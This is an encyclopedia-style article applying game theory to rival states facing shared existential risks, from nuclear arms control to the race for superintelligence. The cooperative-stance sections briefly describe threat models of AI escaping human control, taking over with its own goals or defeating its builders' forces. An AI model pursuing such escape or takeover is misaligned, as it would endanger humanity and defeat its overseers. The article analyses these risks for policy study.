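# Adversarial and cooperative approaches to shared existential risks

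## What a shared existential risk is and which games it can create

A shared existential risk is a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and that would strike all rivals no matter who caused it. The usual examples are a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The states that face such a danger are often enemies for other reasons, and strategists disagree about how they should respond. Some think a state is safest when it stays ahead of its enemy and deters it, while others think the shared danger is the greater threat and that only joint restraint or joint work will reduce it. Much of this debate uses the language of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

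Premature extinction is the plainest case of an existential catastrophe. The timing matters because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only with the heat death of the universe. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its future for good. For the risk to be shared, the parties must also have a common interest in avoiding the catastrophe. A war that ruins one country and leaves its enemy standing is a disaster, but it does not give the two countries that common interest.

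### How the harm arises

ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* separates dangers that come from outside human affairs, such as an asteroid, from those people create. The dangers that set rivals against each other mostly belong to the second group, which divides roughly into three kinds.

The first kind is deliberate use, in which someone intends the harm, as in a nuclear attack or the release of a weaponised virus. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes a small group bent on wide destruction from a conflict among large numbers of people, such as a war. The paper notes that in most wars each side does harm only as a means to something else, and some settlement would have left everybody better off.

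In an accident or a loss of control, nobody intends the catastrophe. For example, a pathogen can escape from a laboratory despite the precautions, or a faulty warning system can set off a nuclear exchange. The risk from AI also belongs in this category. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry more about a machine far more capable than people, whose goals harm them as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need, than about a machine that hates them.

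Damage can also accumulate more slowly, through the ordinary actions of very many people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a risk latent while people do not know of the damage, and a commons risk once they know but carry on. Burning fossil fuels has been both. Gases released in many small amounts also thinned the ozone layer. Neither danger may be large enough to count as existential, though climate change might be if the climate is much more sensitive to greenhouse gases than expected.

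How a danger arises determines how much a rival's good behaviour reduces it. If the danger is deliberate use, a threat of retaliation can help by changing the rival's intentions. A threat does much less to prevent a laboratory leak, because the staff don't intend one. Where harm accumulates, a state that holds back alone bears the whole burden of its restraint but removes only its own share of the damage.

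GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* objects to sorting all AI risks into misuse and accident, because AI may also destabilize nuclear deterrence without anyone misusing it or any system failing. Rendall and colleagues describe one route, in which rivalry itself is part of the cause because a race speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

### Two stances

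An adversarial stance is a policy that treats the rival as the main threat and seeks safety through a lead, denial or deterrence. A cooperative stance treats the shared danger as the main threat and seeks safety through joint restraint or joint work. Either policy can run contrary to a state's feelings toward its rival. Explaining British naval policy to Japan between the wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. But a navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off other countries' trade, and Jervis (1978) remarks in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that British desires were not the problem. Khrushchev had no friendly feelings to display during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet he took a cooperative step when he offered to withdraw his missiles and assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully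 attack the United States.

One state can also hold both stances towards the same rival at the same time. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against the other, and both signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. A state can even hold both stances on a single issue. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missile sites against attack. These analysts still wanted to deter the Soviet Union, but they also wanted it to have less reason to fire first.

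### Four payoffs and two matrices

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* divides interactions into fully cooperative ones, where all parties have the same objectives; fully competitive ones, where whatever helps one party hurts the rest; and mixed-motive ones. Rivals under a shared existential risk are normally in a mixed-motive interaction, because they all want to survive but each also wants to prevail over the others.

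The simplest model has two sides, each of which can cooperate (hold back a dangerous capability) or defect (press ahead with it). Four letters stand for what a side can receive:

- T, the temptation: it defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward: both cooperate.
- P, the punishment: both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it cooperates while the other defects.

Everything now depends on how the sides rank these four. In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T, R, P, S. The name comes from a story that Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, retells. The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. A prisoner who informs on a silent partner goes free, and the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both stay silent they get light sentences; if both inform, moderate ones. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like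 this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever it believes about B, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both defect and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

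Mutual defection is here the only Nash equilibrium, which means a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. It is only a place where neither side, acting by itself, has a reason to move. (This holds for a single play. If the two expect to meet again and again, cooperation can become rational even here.)

Officials reasoned in this way long before the theory existed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one; if both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have spent a good deal of money. The memorandum favoured building but, as Jervis observes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would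 build. It therefore left out the cell for R, and with it the question of whether Britain would have liked that outcome best.

That question separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters surround a stag. If all of them stay at their posts they will eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, he eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The order is now R, T, P, S, and the same four numbers give:

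| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only R and T have swapped places, but A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B cooperates, A should cooperate too (4 against 3), and if B defects, A should defect (2 against 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but they can still get stuck in mutual defection if each fears that the other will defect.

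Whether A should cooperate depends on how likely it thinks B is to cooperate. Call this probability p. If A cooperates, it gets 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. If A defects, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. So if A thinks B is 60% likely to cooperate, it should still defect, even though mutual cooperation is its best outcome.

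Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, has convenient names for the two pressures at work. "Greed" is T − R, the extra that a side gets by exploiting a cooperator. "Fear" is P − S, the loss it avoids by not being the one exploited. Fear is 2 in both matrices above. Greed is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the stag hunt. So the stag hunt contains no greed at all, and fear alone can wreck it. For any stag hunt the necessary confidence works out as

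p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The threshold varies a good deal with the size of the payoffs. Clifton's own stag hunt has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a threshold of one half. The threshold is higher for a hunter Jervis imagines, who will starve if he does not eat that day and may well chase the rabbit even though he likes venison and trusts his companions. If we set his S at −10 and keep the rest of the matrix the same, he needs to be about 92% sure that they will hunt the stag. The order of the payoffs determines which game it is and where its equilibria lie, but a player who is unsure of the other also needs to know how large the payoffs are. Oye's claim that only the order matters in games played once does not hold for such a player.

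The formula also supports Jervis's list of changes that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, and a larger loss when both defect. Each of these lowers the threshold. His remaining item, a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate, raises p.

Three other games complete the set.

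- **Chicken** has the order T, R, S, P, as when two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Mutual defection is the worst result for both, so the advantage goes to whichever side first convinces the other that it will not give way.
- **Deadlock** arises when at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. No bargain can then help both: if two powers would each rather race than limit their arms, they will race.
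- **Harmony** is the case in which each side does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Nobody needs an agreement, just as a convinced free trader wants open ports even when the neighbours close theirs.

The games are closely related. Bryan Bruns (2018) describes how a change in the ranking of outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a further change turns the stag hunt into a game with no conflict. A policy that alters the payoffs can therefore encourage cooperation within a given game, and may also change which game the players face.

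### What makes rivals wary

In a security dilemma, measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. States therefore often frighten one another even when they want only to keep what they have, unlike hunters in a stag hunt, who threaten nobody by staying at their posts. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the Germans could see that the British navy threatened their colonies and trade.

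The dilemma is a process that raises the fear in whichever of the five games the two sides are playing. It most strongly affects those whom a mistake would hurt most. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Channel protected Britain, which could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all round it and could not wait, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs. Another difficulty is that no government can bind its successors. A rival that sincerely wants peace today may want something else in ten years, when it will still have the arms it built for defence.

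This is one reason states care about relative gains, meaning what a party gains compared with its rival. Jervis argues that a state benefits even from an improvement that goes entirely to the other side, because it makes the other side more likely to cooperate. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the improvement does not make the other side better able to threaten the state later.

The stag hunt above shows how much that condition matters. If each side cares only about the difference between its own payoff and the other's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth zero, defecting alone is worth 3, and cooperating alone is worth −3, so the two sides no longer have a common interest. With milder envy, each side subtracts only a fraction of the other's payoff from its own. Once that fraction passes one quarter, T exceeds R and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.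 A catastrophe that kills both sides is the exception, because it leaves neither side ahead.

The extreme case of relative gains is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. For a side that thinks such a lead is within reach, T may be enormous and S close to the loss of its independence. Jervis considers the loss of sovereignty the worst consequence of being exploited. American officials disagreed about how dangerous a rival's lead would be when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe all but certain. In the AI debate, the answer depends on whether machine intelligence might improve itself so fast that no one could catch the first state to reach it. Rendall and colleagues report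 fears that such a state could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

### Which game is it?

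Building a weapon and using it can be different games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay, treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that builds them alone can extort something from one that did not. It treats using them as a stag hunt, provided that both sides could strike back after an attack. Its illustrative payoffs for the stag hunt are 0 if both refrain, −2 for striking alone, −4 if both strike and −5 for being struck while refraining. By the formula above, refraining is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to refrain.

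The essay mainly argues against the claim that nobody can stop the race to advanced AI. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that others will act on the same incentive. The first motive is greed and the second is fear, and only greed creates a prisoner's dilemma. The essay replies that the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control is high enough, given how bad the sides think that would be.

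Both readings could be wrong. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Scholars had used them to suggest that conflict comes more from the lack of a world authority than from aggressive governments. Heeding this warning, Oye argues that an observer who sees conflict should first suspect deadlock, where the parties have no common interest, before asking why they failed to realise one.

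It is hard to tell which game is being played, because that depends on the payoffs leaders believe they face, and leaders have reasons to misstate them. A government that says it would stop if its rival stopped may be describing a stag hunt, or it may be hiding a deadlock in which it would continue regardless. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint does little unless something else changes the payoffs. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a deadlock. The disagreement between the adversarial and cooperative stances is therefore largely about which of these games governments face.

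## The case for an adversarial stance

Most people who favour an adversarial stance care about the shared danger, and many would welcome an agreement they could trust. But they doubt that rivals can make one that lasts, and they think relying on one is more dangerous for a state than staying ahead. Part of their case comes from international relations theory and applies to any rivalry. The rest depends on what a particular technology would give to whoever got it first.

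### Promises nobody can enforce

A firm can sue a partner for breaking a contract, but no court has the power to make a strong state obey. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) defended the realist school, which treats anarchy as the main fact of world politics. He was arguing against liberal scholars who thought international institutions could help states cooperate despite it. For realists, Grieco wrote, anarchy makes states less willing to cooperate "even when they share common interests".

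On Grieco's account, a state has reason to hesitate to cooperate even if it is sure that the other side will keep its word. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes his central claim, that a state's basic goal in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Because a state's safety ultimately depends on its strength compared with others, it will refuse or leave an arrangement if it thinks its partner is gaining more, even when its own gains are large. Grieco expressed this as a formula in which a state subtracts some multiple of its partner's advantage from its own payoff.

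Suppose two rivals consider freezing a dangerous line of research. An immediate freeze preserves the leader's advantage for as long as the pact lasts, while letting the other side catch up first means the leader gives up that advantage. In either case both may be safer from an accident, but one of them has a complaint that Grieco would consider rational.

Lieshout accepts the realist premises but thinks Grieco is too pessimistic, because Grieco compares the partners' gains with each other and neglects what would happen without the deal. A state may hate that its ally profits more from an alliance, but it will still sign if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. The same reasoning applies if the common enemy is a catastrophe. But the argument depends heavily on the destruction being certain. If the catastrophe has a few per cent chance of happening and is decades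 away, a state can still care a good deal about who gains more, so Lieshout's objection is weaker when the danger is small or unclear to either side.

### The fear of being overtaken

Promises can fail even between states that understand each other perfectly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there are settlements both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later have the power and a reason to break.

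When A is growing stronger and B is not, A would gladly promise to be moderate later, because it does not want B to attack while B still can. But B knows that once A is strong, it will ask for whatever its strength can get. B may therefore attack now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that this can happen even if B does not expect A to attack. In 1914 German leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried that a stronger Russia's policy in the Balkans could threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

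Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power has to shift before bargaining breaks down. In his model two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. War gives the whole benefit to the winner for good but destroys a fraction d of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and from the next period onwards with probability p + Δ. If the declining state fights at once, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) per period. If it waits, it must later concede what the rising state could win by force, (p + Δ)(1 − d), and keeps only the remainder. When both states care enough about the future for the first period hardly to matter, the declining state does better to fight now if

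Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefit and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%, the declining state gets 0.56 per period by fighting now and 0.44 by waiting. Both states would prefer a permanent split, with 0.65 for the declining state and 0.35 for the rising one, to fighting now. But once the rising state is stronger, it could get 0.56 by force, so it wouldn't keep accepting 0.35.

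The same inequality also limits the argument. Once war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy it, since Δ cannot exceed 1. A declining nuclear power therefore has little reason to start a nuclear war. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and predicts a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Most supporters of an adversarial stance conclude only that a state should avoid becoming the declining side, because it could not then rely on its rival's promises for safety. Fearon also mentions that a rising state can help avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, which reduces Δ in a way that a promise does not. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by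 letting their rivals take compensation.

Powell gives another reason to doubt that better understanding will bring rivals together. In the 1930s the British government did not know how much Hitler wanted, and concessions made sense as long as one might satisfy him. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that no concession would satisfy him, and so more willing to fight. Two governments may mistrust each other because of a misunderstanding, or because they understand each other correctly and are in a deadlock.

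### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray extended this doubt to all attempts to limit weapons by treaty. In *House of Cards* (1992), he concluded that arms control has never worked because it never can. He based this on what he called the arms control paradox, that the more two states are inclined to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Bauer summarizes the paradox in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*: arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Two friendly states could limit their fleets by treaty without much trouble, but they don't need to because neither fears the other's fleet.

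Gray's successors add that a treaty with a hostile state can be worse than none. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, a title that repeats Gray's subtitle, thinks Americans assume their opponents want the same things they do, and calls this assumption "culturally egotistical". According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, Washington then tends to value the process of arms control for its own sake. This makes it reluctant to confront an opponent that breaks the terms, and it keeps observing both the text and the spirit of an agreement long after the opponent has stopped observing either. If this is right, a broken pact leaves the honest side in a weaker position than when it signed, because it has held back for years while its opponent has not.

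The paradox seems to leave out some of the games described in the previous section. Gray's "impossible" cases are deadlocks and his "unnecessary" ones resemble harmony, but the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt lie between them. In those two games, both sides may dislike each other intensely and still prefer joint restraint to a race, so an agreement is useful and at least conceivable. Gray's argument is also strongest when the danger comes from weapons aimed at the rival, because wanting to harm the rival then means wanting to keep the weapons. It is weaker for accidents, since a government can detest its rival and still not want the rival's laboratories to leak.

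The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* finds this line of argument incomplete, because pursuing arms restraint can itself improve political relations between rivals. It admits that this has become harder, since leaders now face domestic political penalties for compromise and agreements must include several unequal nuclear powers rather than two. Only the history of treaties can show how often restraint improves relations.

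### When the first to finish takes everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, depends on his belief that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead can be. A coalition with an advantage of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

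This is why Aschenbrenner thinks, as quoted in the previous section, that arms control around superintelligence would be unstable. "Breakout", a sudden dash by one party to the forbidden capability, would be too tempting. He considers the nuclear agreements of the 1980s stable because they left each superpower with thousands of weapons. If one side had secretly built some more, the other could still have destroyed it in return, so cheating gained little. He thinks disarmament to very low numbers would be unstable, because a small hidden arsenal would then overmatch everybody else. He also considers agreements made during rapid technological change unstable, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. An agreement on superintelligence would have both problems, because nobody would hold the capability and the technology would be moving fast.

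Hunter Ash goes further in a 2026 post that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length. Nuclear deterrence relies on a state being able to own weapons for decades without using them. Ash argues that for those who fear superintelligence, no such pause exists: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that keeps a promise not to build superintelligence therefore also gives up its means of retaliation. If a rival builds it in secret and manages to control it, the first state has lost, and it is too late to start building.

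Fearon illustrates the same predicament with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Repetition can make cooperation rational in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because each player can punish a betrayal in the next round, but a gunslinger shot in the back has no next round in which to retaliate. Fearon concludes that repetition cannot make cooperation rational in such a case, however much the two care about the future.

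Ash's argument depends on two disputable premises. One is that the first machine would be decisive almost at once, which the sceptics in the previous section deny. The other is that the work would stay hidden until it was finished. If a rival could see the project a year before completion, it would have a year to respond before the machine could be used.

### The view in policy

Governments have taken up this reasoning. The AI Action Plan that the United States published in July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The paper also cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every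 kind of mental work. Companies have used the argument too. OpenAI opposed certain rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race with China. In 2026 Ash was still writing that there is "no pause button".

A government that races to build AGI avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitor's. The United States does the latter by restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy Aschenbrenner praises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly which state gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

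None of the four is about how dangerous the technology itself is. People who want to race disagree about that, and some think the shared danger is small. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Ash says his views are about as far as possible from those of people who worry about AI safety, and he accepts their premises only for the sake of argument. If there were good evidence that AI systems might escape control, people who reason this way would lose much of their case for racing.

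Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks during the rise of superintelligence and thinks humanity survived the Cold War partly by luck, but he fears a rival's victory more. He argues that a dictator with robotic police and soldiers who always obey would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, so a tyranny that would once have ended might now last forever. If he is right, defeat could also permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and the choice is between two existential risks. More evidence about accidents will not settle that choice by itself, because it also depends on what the rival would do after winning. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and relies on its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of freedom in Hong Kong.

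People who accept the danger have a further reason to press on. They argue that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, progresses mainly by studying and using the most advanced systems. If so, slowing the race would also slow safety research, and restraint would improve safety less than it seems to.

### A disaster that also strikes the winner

The obvious objection is that winning does not protect a state that loses control of the AI it has built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this objection to Ash, arguing that the risk of losing control, which can turn the race into a stag hunt, also gives a state a reason to hold back even if no rival can retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the racers' four assumptions and still conclude that racing harms the likely winner. They list several routes to catastrophe, including a takeover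 by AI with its own goals, a preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that each follow instructions. These routes rest on different premises, so rejecting one does not rule out the others.

Aschenbrenner replies that a secure lead is the best protection against such a disaster. A state far enough ahead can slow down when it matters most. It might stop for six months in the middle of the critical period, or move much of its computing power from making systems stronger to making them safe. Nobody would dare to do this in a close race. He also thinks only a leader could enforce safety rules on others, and he cites the United States' offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build bombs. That precedent is less helpful than he suggests, because the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for nearly twenty years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened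 for signature in 1968, and it had helped to draft the text.

Whether the reply works depends on the length of the lead. After Aschenbrenner's six-month pause, a state that began with a two-year lead is still eighteen months ahead, while one that began with a two-month lead is four months behind if its rival kept going. Since Aschenbrenner believes that a few months might decide everything, the second state will not pause. He acknowledges this himself, writing that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety" and that even a victory would probably be pyrrhic. A lead may therefore be long enough to win but too short to allow caution. Faster technological progress widens the gap between the lead needed to win and the lead needed to be careful, because each month matters more and a state gives up more by pausing.

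The leader must also know how long its lead is. If it thinks it is a year ahead but its rival has stolen its work, it loses the race by pausing in good faith. In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered theft from American laboratories so easy that he expected China to match the United States unless security improved very soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that some dangers could materialise long after the first AGI exists, so the lead would have to last through several pauses.

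A lead of two years avoids much of this but creates a commitment problem. To the lagging state, it looks like the large, rapid shift in power that Powell's inequality describes. Aschenbrenner expects that state to have strong incentives to disable its rival's computing centres before the gap becomes permanent. To prevent this, he proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits, in return for Chinese acceptance of safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. But the guarantee would come from a state about to become strong enough to break it without penalty, and by Fearon's argument, a weaker state should not believe such a promise. China might accept anyway if its only alternative were a ruinous war. If it could instead set the American project back by limited sabotage, at a cost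 far below half of what is at stake, Powell's inequality suggests it might well prefer to try.

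## The case for a cooperative stance

Most supporters of a cooperative stance accept that rivals are hostile and that nobody can enforce rivals' promises, but they argue that no state, however strong, can make itself safe from a shared danger alone. This idea dates from the nuclear age. More recently, researchers have used it to argue against the race to superintelligence, saying that anyone who accepts the reasons for racing should be afraid to race.

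### Cooperation between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as a part of military strategy. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls their definition the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin wrote that a state's military relation with a potential enemy "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to keep down the costs and risks of arming, and to limit the violence if war comes.

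Arms control in this sense need not mean fewer weapons. Schelling compared two opposing retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. A weapon that can destroy cities but cannot hit the other side's missiles gives nobody a reason to strike first, so both sides may be safer if each keeps such weapons and protects them. A general could support this for purely national reasons. This approach also partly answers Gray's paradox, because Schelling and Halperin begin with states that might fight and look for the interests they still share.

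States can share an interest in limiting what they spend on arms. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that arm partly because weapons influence how they settle other disputes. Two states may therefore build up their forces even if neither plans to attack. If they do so at the same pace, both may end up with less money and no better bargaining position.

The Palme Commission, an independent body led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, went further in *Common Security* (1982). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*, its 17 members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Soviet Central Committee. "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense", they wrote. SIPRI (1985), a Swedish peace research institute, explained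 that this is because a country's security depends on how its adversaries act and react, so in the long run no country can secure itself just by deciding how to deploy its own forces. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* lists the commission's principles, including that military superiority cannot bring security.

Schelling and Halperin wanted to make deterrence more stable, while the commission wanted security to rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction". Trade unions and peace groups revived that phrase in ITUC's *Common Security 2022*, which credits the commission's report with helping to inspire Gorbachev and Reagan to end the Cold War. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* records Gorbachev saying that security between the two powers could only be "mutual", but similar vocabulary is weak evidence that the report changed Soviet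 policy.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) deals with the practical obstacles to agreement. Keohane was one of the liberal scholars Grieco was arguing against, yet he too assumed selfish states with no authority above them. He asked whether the rich market economies would go on cooperating as American dominance declined. Governments often miss bargains that would benefit them all, he argued, because each deal takes a lot of work to negotiate and because they lack reliable information about one another. An international institution reduces both problems and discourages cheating, even without a power that can punish states. Governments that already share rules and procedures don't have to start each negotiation from scratch, and regular reporting lets them see who complies. Cheating also damages a government's reputation with others it expects to deal with again on many issues.

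*The Political Economy of International Trade Cooperation* (Oatley, 2019) similarly describes the World Trade Organization as supplying common standards, spreading information about whether governments meet them, and helping to settle disputes. Trade is a favourable case for cooperation, though, because a government that discovers an unfair tariff has lost some exports but can still retaliate. It may have no such opportunity if it discovers that a rival has finished building a superintelligence. Keohane's evidence also came mainly from economic relations among countries that were already allies.

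### How a race could defeat its own purpose

The Palme Commission thought neither side could become safe by growing stronger, because nobody could win a nuclear war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make military superiority worth having again. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that trying to gain it would be too dangerous even if he is right.

They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also grant that states are well informed, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what else would be true if both beliefs were correct.

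The first danger is war. Aschenbrenner himself expects a state falling behind to be tempted to disable its rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman think China might try this with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond to a limited attack with nuclear weapons. In a war game they cite, states behind in the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

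Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then they are not racing to build it, and the leader has no need to race either.
- **It keeps the project secret.** This is unlikely, given the energy, buildings and staff the work would take. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
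- **Its rivals think they can win, so they prefer not to risk an attack.** In that case the race is very close, and the leader does not have the spare time for safety that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

The first of these answers does not cover the case where a state hurries because its rivals have not yet understood, and expects to finish before they do.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that anyone who believes AI would give a decisive advantage should consider loss of control both worse and more likely. A machine that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And it would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. At that speed, developers would have little time to check whether control methods that worked on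 weaker systems still worked.

Even if the winner avoided both war and loss of control, a company, a project leader or part of the security services would control the system. Whoever controlled it would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over other countries, so a coup would be much easier. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win to protect liberal democracy, but Katzke and Futerman reply that a hurried and secret American project could end it at home. This argument has less force for a government that already rules without free elections, although its leaders might also fear losing power to whoever ran the project.

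A state that builds superintelligence would face these dangers even if its rival held back, so Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. By the formula given earlier for the stag hunt, a state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. But this result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which would be far higher than 2 for someone who thinks a careful leader would probably keep control and then be safe from every rival.

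### Higher costs and a less certain prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt, but they change the payoffs one at a time, which makes it easier to see which claims their conclusion depends on. As before, T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for a mutual race and S for holding back alone.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
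| The racers' own view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

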